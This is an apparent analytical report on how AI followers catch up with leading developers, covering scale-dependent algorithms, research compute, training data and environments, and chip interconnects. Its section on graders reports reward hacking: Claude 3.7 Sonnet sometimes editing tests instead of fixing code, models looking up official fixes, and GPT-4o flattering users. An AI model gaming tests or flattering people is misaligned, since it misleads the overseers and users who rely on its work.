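The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its loss falls faster. Reducible loss falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, so matching a Transformer run with compute C takes an LSTM run with compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Giving a Transformer ten times the compute therefore cuts reducible loss by the same factor as giving an LSTM 24 times the compute.

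Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and added up the gains since the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Later changes to the Transformer, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
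| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Chinchilla's split gives little gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the team's formula puts the gain at about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since the LSTM might come to a factor of 20.

The later changes improved efficiency surprisingly little. The team took a modern Transformer and reversed four of them at once, including the change to how the network tracks word order. Multiplying their separate effects predicts a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. Most of the 2.6 in the table comes from mixture of experts, which the team didn't test. They used a constant twofold gain taken from other papers.

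That constant may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain from mixture of experts at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain growing with compute in both. If so, scale-dependent techniques account for more than 88%. Some techniques instead favour the developer with fewer chips. Filtering out poor training text, for example, seems to help small runs but eventually hurt very large ones.

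### Why both sides gain and the gap still widens

A scale-dependent technique benefits the developer with more compute more. Based on the fitted slopes, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have a reducible loss 17% higher than the leader's if both trained LSTMs, and 24% higher if both trained Transformers. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers would make the follower's model much better but still widen the leader's advantage.

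It also becomes hard to tell how much of a leader's efficiency comes from new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all built the same way. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, even though nothing new has been invented, and doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. So when a follower sees the leader's "algorithmic efficiency" rise, the only cause may be that the leader bought more chips.

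Scale-dependent ideas are also hard to recognise in small experiments. Suppose a method halves efficiency at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its efficiency relative to the standard method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It breaks even at 10²¹ FLOP and is 32 times as efficient at 10²⁶. A laboratory whose largest experiments use 10²⁰ FLOP would reject it.

Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports. A developer that can afford large tests depends less on judgement about which ideas will work at scale. Forethought argues that in a big enough run, even a badly built Transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM.

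A small laboratory can therefore learn from disclosures which ideas still work in large runs, something it can't learn from its own experiments. It can adopt those ideas at once, but they will help less in its smaller runs.

### How far to trust very small models

The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The final experiments took three days on eight old chips. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimates for real models extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

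Over that distance, a small error in a slope causes a large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder test, which also shifts the curves where the team had measurements, gives a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case. LSTMs may also look worse than they should, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs.

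So the 352 and 88% figures are rough. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because the fitted slopes clearly differ and an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern.

The experiments also leave out improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes. They measured performance on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

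Patel and Han think the work on models mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and getting around limits on memory and speed. A developer that only trains small models gets little from such fixes. The gains from better data may shrink in larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Nobody has published the same experiment at frontier scale.

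### What it takes to discover a technique

Barnett listed 36 pretraining techniques used in two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, drawing on the reports about them. For each technique, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. A machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips would have been fast enough for about half of the techniques. About half also needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

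| Technique | Compute in the original experiments |
|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4×10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to encode word order (2021) | 1×10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1×10²³ |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving attention method (2024) | 1.6×10²³ |
| Meta's multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once (2024) | 3.9×10²³ |

Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody has to train a whole model to show that they work. Some still needed many chips for a short time. Microsoft's ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s and doesn't help anyone training on a single chip.

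Among techniques that took a meaningful amount of compute to develop, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, nearly a third of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the amount needed to develop a technique has shrunk relative to those runs.

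These figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later work to check that an idea holds up at scale, and everything that closed laboratories don't publish. The total compute used to find a technique could therefore be well above the published figure, even if the experiment that finally worked needed little. However, researchers with fewer chips might have found the same technique with less compute than was actually used.

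Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, while Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may slow it substantially. They can both be right, because Barnett estimates the compute needed to discover an algorithm, and Gundlach and colleagues mostly estimate the benefit of using it. Both studies include the Transformer, whose experiments would have run on a fraction of one modern chip but which gave a gain of several hundredfold at 2023 compute levels. A country short of chips could have invented the Transformer and still benefited much less from it.

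The Transformer was also easy to recognise as an advance, since it was already well ahead in small runs. Chinchilla's experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer's, because establishing how large models behave required training fairly large ones. For discoveries like Chinchilla's, a shortage of chips hinders the research itself.

### What a follower saves by skipping the failures

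Published costs of single techniques are a poor guide to the cost of a whole research programme, and company accounts are more useful. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, and did the same for OpenAI.

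| Developer | Research and development compute, about one year | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Suppose a follower wants to reproduce everything OpenAI released in that year, and can avoid a share s of the other spending because it knows what worked. As a fraction of OpenAI's bill, it would pay

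0.096 + 0.904 × (1 − s)

It pays 55% of what OpenAI paid if it avoids half of the other spending, and 19% if it avoids 90%. With perfect knowledge it pays 9.6%, a saving of just over tenfold, which is the most that disclosure can save it.

A tenfold saving would not have been enough for MiniMax and Z.ai to match OpenAI's final runs. Those runs cost about $480 million, while the two companies together had $357 million for all their research and development compute. Even if OpenAI had shared all its research, they could not have paid for the same runs.

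In practice, MiniMax and Z.ai still spent a lot on work other than final runs. MiniMax spent much less on it per dollar of final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that learns from the leaders, but Z.ai spent only a little less. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without their final runs, the share of its spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, although that is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Final runs make up a larger share of the computing than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

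Followers keep running experiments partly because a published technique still needs testing in a new setting. In 2022, OpenAI published a method for training models to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, after experiments that used 6.6×10²² FLOP. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek later used 8.6×10²² FLOP to test the method, more than OpenAI had. DeepSeek also used 1.7×10²³ FLOP to test its own version of Meta's multi-token prediction. Together the two sets of tests took about 8% as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3. That is manageable for two techniques, but a model contains dozens, so testing them all could take much more compute.

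Testing improvements one at a time isn't enough either, as the gap between 3.55 and 1.33 in the Transformer experiments shows. A follower that copies ten improvements can't expect its total gain to equal the product of the published gains. It also has to choose settings again for its own model and data. To choose the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), Gundlach and colleagues tried eight values at each of 11 model sizes. Each trial used 5% of the usual amount of text, so the trials at each size added up to 40% of a normal run.

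Besides failed work, the "other spending" includes generating training data, which a follower may have to repeat, and research for future models. A company that stopped doing that research could only copy others. Epoch AI points out that the leaders also get ideas from laboratories with fewer chips, by reading their papers and examining their open models.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

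A follower short of compute could hire more people. Careful researchers might choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They model research effort as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

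where K is research compute, L is the amount of research labour and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The important number is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*. Above 1, a company can largely replace one input with the other. Below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole effort.

Compute became much cheaper over the period while salaries rose, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. This suggests that they can easily substitute compute for researchers, and it gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58. With equal weights on the two inputs, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute could then match the leader's research effort with 2.5 times as many researchers.

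Whitfill and Wu's alternative model leads to the opposite conclusion. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, so it replaces K with research compute divided by training compute. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. The model's estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers don't help. In that case, a follower that could run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments as the leader would be limited to a tenth of the leader's research effort, however many people it hired.

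We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the alternative model, this assumption implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, although the model is supposed to track how that number changes. Denain and Wu's figures suggest a very different ratio for OpenAI. Because the regression uses only changes, a ratio that was wrong by the same factor throughout wouldn't affect the result, but one that drifted over the decade could change it completely.

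Better figures would have to come from the companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running models as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

Researchers may also find ways to rely less on large experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions better extrapolation from small tests, cheaper experiments, and ideas that need no experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, a laboratory that can reliably predict the results of a large run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Scaling laws already allow some of this prediction, though they work best when researchers already understand how a method behaves at scale.

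Under the alternative model, a follower that is content to train smaller models is also at less of a disadvantage. If its research compute and its training runs are both a tenth of the leader's, it can run just as many experiments relative to the size of its own models, and so keep finding improvements that work at that size. But it needs experiments as large as the leader's to find out what works in models of the leader's size.

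## Data and training environments that rivals cannot download

A rival with the training recipe and enough chips still needs training data. Anyone can download some of it for free, but the rest exists only because a developer paid experts to write it or because many people use the developer's product.

### AlphaFold and the public archive

An advance is easiest to copy when the data is already public. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists have added to since 1971. The academic team that built RoseTTAFold within seven months used the same archive.

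RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. That is 43,000 chip-hours, or $86,000 at $2 an hour, which a university could afford. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 1.4×10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3×10²¹. The estimate seems to use the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the team used the chip's faster matrix units at the same 30% utilisation, the total would be about 5.8×10²¹ FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2 used.

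The structures would have been much harder to replace. The archive's American operators have estimated that redoing one structure in the laboratory would cost about $100,000, which comes to $17 billion for all 170,000. They had already been paid for, mostly with public money.

AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, came out in May 2024. DeepMind described the method in detail but held back the code for six months. Four months after the paper, the startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of fitting small molecules to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. A team at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, a fully open model of similar accuracy. These copies appeared sooner and matched the original more closely than RoseTTAFold had, presumably because their developers had the published method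 as well as the data.

### Five kinds of data

Developers of language models use a mixture of data, and much of it has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

| Data | What full disclosure gives a follower | What the follower still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Sources, filters and proportions | Staff and compute to collect and filter it |
| Licensed or purchased text | A list of what to buy | Its own licences or copies |
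| Expert-written examples | Topics and instructions, or everything if the files get out | Experts' time |
| Reinforcement learning environments | The design, or everything if the files get out | Software, tasks, graders and regular replacements |
| Logs of how people use a product | The method for learning from them | Users |

Companies that sell text for AI training rarely sell it exclusively. In early 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google train on its posts for a reported $60 million a year, and it signed a deal with OpenAI three months later. A follower can also buy a license, but the price is harder for a small company to afford. Reddit's reported $60 million annual fee is over 40% of what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in about a year.

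Expert-written examples show a model how a professional would do work such as writing a legal opinion or valuing a company. Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) per task, and a task can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

Training examples are files, so a thief who copies them gets their full value. In March 2026 the group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes from Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to produce training data. The stolen data allegedly included source code and video interviews with experts. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* suggests that such companies could be a weak link through which outsiders copy data that laboratories spent heavily on. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina,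 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business over the breach.

### How developers build and check an environment

An environment is a simulated workplace for a model. It might be a copy of a software project, a spreadsheet program or a travel website, along with the actions the model can take there. Each task adds an instruction and a *grader*, which scores the result. If the task is to build a pivot table, the grader might compare the model's table with a correct one. When a task has no single right answer, another language model often marks the work against criteria written by an expert.

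Developers can produce coding tasks almost automatically. SemiAnalysis describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, was built from 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 open-source projects. A program keeps the proposals that solved a clearly described problem and changed the project's tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and the program runs the tests with and without the human programmer's fix. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails without the fix, those failing tests all pass with it, and no other test breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original proposals.

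A related method, SWE-smith, can produce many tasks from a single project by planting bugs in working code and keeping the ones that break at least one test. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main public code-sharing site.

Office tasks take more human effort to build. For one recent set, Mercor had 256 professionals, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, each spend five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). That adds up to between five and ten years of work for one person.

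A faulty grader can do more harm than no task at all, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

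Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding task. One fixes the bug, three alter the tests, and twelve fail. The grader passes the correct fix and the three attempts that altered the tests. DeepSeek's formula gives each of these four an advantage of 1.73, so three-quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. If the grader also rejects an unusual but correct fix, the model learns to avoid a method that works.

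Such faults are common even in well-known tests. Huang and Wang (2026) report in *AI 数据公司凶猛* that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. For the check, OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the fault rate across the whole test is probably lower.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories and found that buyers cared most about resistance to this kind of cheating. One researcher mentioned models that looked up the official fix in a later version of the same project. Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

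### What environments cost

According to SemiAnalysis, a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000, with the occasional complex software task costing $20,000.

These prices make more sense when compared with what a developer spends on compute for each task. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that spending at about $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task can waste a much larger sum. The estimate clearly describes rich developers, though. DeepSeek put its post-training budget for V3.2 at no less than 10% of pretraining cost. If the true figure was close to 10%, the whole budget came to only about $21 per coding task. A follower with so little compute per task has good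 reason to take tasks from public code, as DeepSeek did, rather than pay $2,000 for one.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. *揭秘Mercor* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from foundation model developers. About two-thirds of the revenue went to Mercor's contractors.

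Leaders still spend far more on compute than on data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, a $1 billion data budget would equal about 2.5% of a year's compute spending. Smaller rivals may be unable to afford that budget, which is nearly three times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research and development compute in about a year.

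### Whether vendors sell the same environments to everyone

Vendors sell some environments to a single developer and others to several. Two founders of environment companies separately told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as an ordinary one. The extra money would roughly make up for the sales a vendor could otherwise expect to make to three or four other buyers.

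*Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that four of the five leading closed American laboratories are paying customers of Halluminate, a startup that simulates financial work. The four may not all have bought the same environments. SemiAnalysis reports that most environment companies keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts, and that Anthropic is often a new company's first customer. Even so, a vendor that has learned to build good environments for one customer can build them faster for the next.

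After Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, then one of the biggest data suppliers, several competitors mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, which also saves it the vendors' margins.

American vendors sell to Chinese developers too. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, and found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge, another large supplier, sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving two of their models, but it gives no test results to show that the environments helped this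 much.

The size of this trade is uncertain. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Its sources were two entrepreneurs, who said they got the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and the figure covers data labelling in general. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for advanced training data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. That is less than Forbes reported for six laboratories alone, though the two figures may count different things.

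Mercor's head says Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to Kulikova in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. At Mercor's early 2026 revenue rate, that is less than about $12 million a year, so most of the $500 million, if the figure is right, goes to other companies. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to attract Chinese developers, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

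### Learning from users

A developer can't quickly gain a large number of users by spending money. Each time a programmer accepts, rejects or undoes a model's suggestion, the company running the product gets a little evidence about what the model should have done.

Cursor described in September 2025 how it trains on this evidence. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. In Cursor's example, the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

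0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This training needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting responses, which took about two hours each time. A rival with last month's logs would have reactions to an older model, which are much less useful for this method.

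The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones. The training seems mainly to have taught the model when not to make a suggestion. That probably helps programmers, but it's a narrower gain than writing better code.

It's much harder to tell how much user data contributed to Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. SemiAnalysis credits user data with letting Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large lab's resources. But Composer 2.5 also had a strong open-weight base model and an unusually large post-training budget. To isolate the effect of the data, Cursor would have to train a second version with the same compute and no user data.

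User data can also make a model worse. Patel and Kourabi attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter people partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences. Some companies with excellent data make little use of it. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people work in its documents and spreadsheets, but SemiAnalysis thinks internal politics, more than technology, has kept it from training Gemini on that behaviour.

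### How long the advantage lasts

Patel and Kourabi call data "the moat" that protects a leader from its competitors. Dagher makes a similar case for the United States as a whole. He cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for specialised training data, and argues that years of feedback from laboratories have given these companies know-how that others can't easily replace.

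The argument that rivals cannot get the data is weak for web text and ordinary coding tasks, because the raw material is public and programs can turn it into tens of thousands of tasks. Prime Intellect, which builds open tools for AI training, runs a public Environments Hub where anyone can share environments (Brown, 2025, *RL Environments at Scale*). A follower can also get worked solutions from a rival's model. Private code is a partial exception. SemiAnalysis believes that buyers have acquired failed startups just to make environments from their code.

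Expert work gives a leader a longer head start, but rivals with money can shorten it. Mercor reported in September 2026 that training an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 specialist tasks raised its score on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, 1,928 tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks and ran the test itself, and the gain may be smaller on work less like the training tasks.

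Followers can find it harder to get good data than to pay for it. In bayesiansapien (2026), Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, says the data on sale there was relatively poor, so researchers spent much of their time building environments themselves. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the workers at the end of the chain got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The supplier labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Large Chinese developers now test a supplier's data by training with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests take compute, so a developer with few chips can check fewer suppliers.

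The leader also has to keep replacing its training environments. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, which is about a threefold to fourfold increase each year. A follower that buys or steals a year-old set may still find it useful for a weaker model, but the set won't help it overtake the leader. A team that can keep producing good tasks is a more durable advantage, which is why the leaders are hiring people to create them in-house.

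Usage data is the best candidate for a lasting advantage, at least for products that people use constantly, but a follower can buy some of it. Huang and Wang report that Chinese model developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for one that includes every step of a task. At the lower prices, ten thousand records cost $1.4 million to $4.3 million. However, these records show how people used another company's product, and the buyer can't test its new model on those people soon after building it.

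## Custom chips and the links between them

A budget in chip-hours measures how much arithmetic a developer can do, but not whether the chips have enough memory to hold the model or can exchange data fast enough to avoid sitting idle. For very large models, memory and communication speed can matter as much as arithmetic.

Even a single chip spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, these take up 52 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, so it would need about 15 milliseconds to read them and only 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A chip that calculated twice as fast but read memory no faster would generate text at almost the same speed. Developers compensate by processing many requests together, so that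 they share each read, and by spreading the model over many chips that read in parallel. The chips then have to combine their results, so the links between them become the next limit.

A *scale-up domain* is a group of chips with links so fast that they can work almost as one large chip. In most Nvidia servers, it is the eight chips in the box. Chips in different domains communicate over a slower network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each chip in the servers DeepSeek used for V3 could send 200 GB a second to chips in the same server but only 50 GB a second to chips elsewhere. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 chips in one domain, and each chip can send 900 GB a second.

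### What a mixture-of-experts model sends for every token

A large mixture-of-experts model has too many experts for one chip, so developers spread them across many chips. At each layer, a small network called the router scores the experts and picks a few for each token. The chip handling the token sends a list of numbers representing it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips return their results, and the first chip adds them up.

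K3 has 896 of these experts in each of 92 layers and picks 16 per token, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Each chosen expert receives a copy of the token, which contains 3,584 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes. Sending 16 copies and returning 16 results takes about 230 kilobytes per layer, or 21 megabytes over the whole model, for a token that represents a few characters of text. Real traffic is somewhat lower because Moonshot's software sends just one copy to a chip that holds several of the chosen experts.

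Zhao and colleagues worked out how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write if links were the only limit. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, as roughly 7,000 numbers that take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over the slower network, the exchange takes

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / (50 × 10⁹) = 121 microseconds

DeepSeek alternates between two batches so that one computes while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. Over V3's 61 layers, that adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, a limit of 67 tokens a second. With links that carry 900 GB a second, the limit rises 18-fold, to about 1,200 tokens a second. Nobody has tested the higher figure. It also overstates what a 72-chip rack can do, because it assumes one expert per chip. V3 has 256 experts to choose from in a layer,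 so that arrangement would take at least 256 chips.

Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, derive a formula for how long the experts' communication takes compared with their computation:

communication time / computation time = (P × F) / (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

P is the number of bytes sent per number, there and back, F is the chip's effective speed, m is the inner width of an expert, B is the link speed, and E is the number of chips that share the experts. With K3's width of 3,072, three bytes per number, 64 chips and an effective speed of 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, communication takes 1.6 times as long as computation at 40 GB a second, which is about what DeepSeek achieved between servers. Even if the two overlapped perfectly, the chips would still have to wait for data. At 900 GB a second, communication takes 7% as long as computation.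 The ratio rises with F, so faster chips on the same links spend a larger share of their time waiting.

A simulation of K3 had similar results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) modelled 192 combinations of network, software settings and ways of dividing up the model, and communication averaged 89% of the completion time. That average includes some bad combinations. The slowest took nearly 16 times as long as the fastest, so a developer that knows how to arrange its machines can avoid much of the delay.

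### Fitting 2.8 trillion parameters

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 TB of memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips has 20.7 TB, so K3 would fill about 7% of it.

The file that Moonshot released is slightly bigger, at 1.56 TB as measured by the cloud company Hyperstack, because the format stores a scaling factor for every 32 numbers and Moonshot kept the attention layers and some other parts at higher precision. Chen and colleagues found that the extra 160 GB is enough to make K3 too big for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200s. It fits on eight B300s, with room left to store about 3.25 million tokens of users' conversations. When Chen and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on such a server, throughput stopped rising beyond eight sessions at once. The server kept discarding text it would soon need again,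 so it could reuse less than 10% of its earlier work, when 95% was possible in theory.

If we assume, as a rough rule, that parameters should take up no more than half the memory, a domain needs 1 TB for every trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 server could comfortably hold a model of about 0.6 trillion parameters, a B300 server 2.3 trillion, and a GB300 rack about 20 trillion.

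These limits are flexible. Hyperstack ran K3 with the model's full million-token context on 32 H100s in four linked servers, at $64 an hour. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* use 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for each copy of the model. Software can also fit more into the same memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a change that splits the record of users' text across eight GB300s instead of storing a full copy on each, which raised capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million.

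A follower with older servers can run K3 but gets less output from each chip. Moonshot recommends systems that join at least 64 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. When running DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 97 tokens a second per user, a GB300 rack produced a million tokens for $0.02. The same output cost $0.12 on AMD's MI355X, which comes in eight-chip servers, even though the AMD chip costs less per hour (SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*). Some of the gap probably comes from AMD's software rather than its links.

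Reinforcement learning needs more memory still, because the developer has to train the model as well as run it. LMSYS trained K3 this way on 64 GB300s. Generating attempts took up to 225 of the 277 gibibytes on each chip and the training program took 155, so the two had to alternate. The team also left the 2.8 trillion original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. A common setup for training every parameter needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, its latest correction and some running averages. For K3 that comes to 45 TB, which would fill two GB300 racks and part of a third, or 70 H100 servers, before the developer loads any text.

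The LoRA run took 12 hours and raised K3's score on AIME 2024 from 13 out of 30 to 23. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong, so K3 may mostly have learned to be brief. The run still shows that a team with 64 of the right chips can do reinforcement learning on a model of this size. According to codepointer, Moonshot itself kept experiments with million-token contexts to a few hundred chips, partly because it used an attention design that saves memory.

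### How the main systems compare

The makers' specifications differ most in how many chips share a domain.

| System | Chips in a domain | Memory per chip | Memory in the domain | Memory bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 server | 8 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 8 TB/s |
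| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 144 GB | 20.7 TB | 4.9 TB/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 128 GB | 49 TB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950 (announced for late 2026) | 8,192 | 144 GB | 1,180 TB | 4 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 ("Ironwood") pod | 9,216 | 192 GB | 1,770 TB | 7.2 TB/s |

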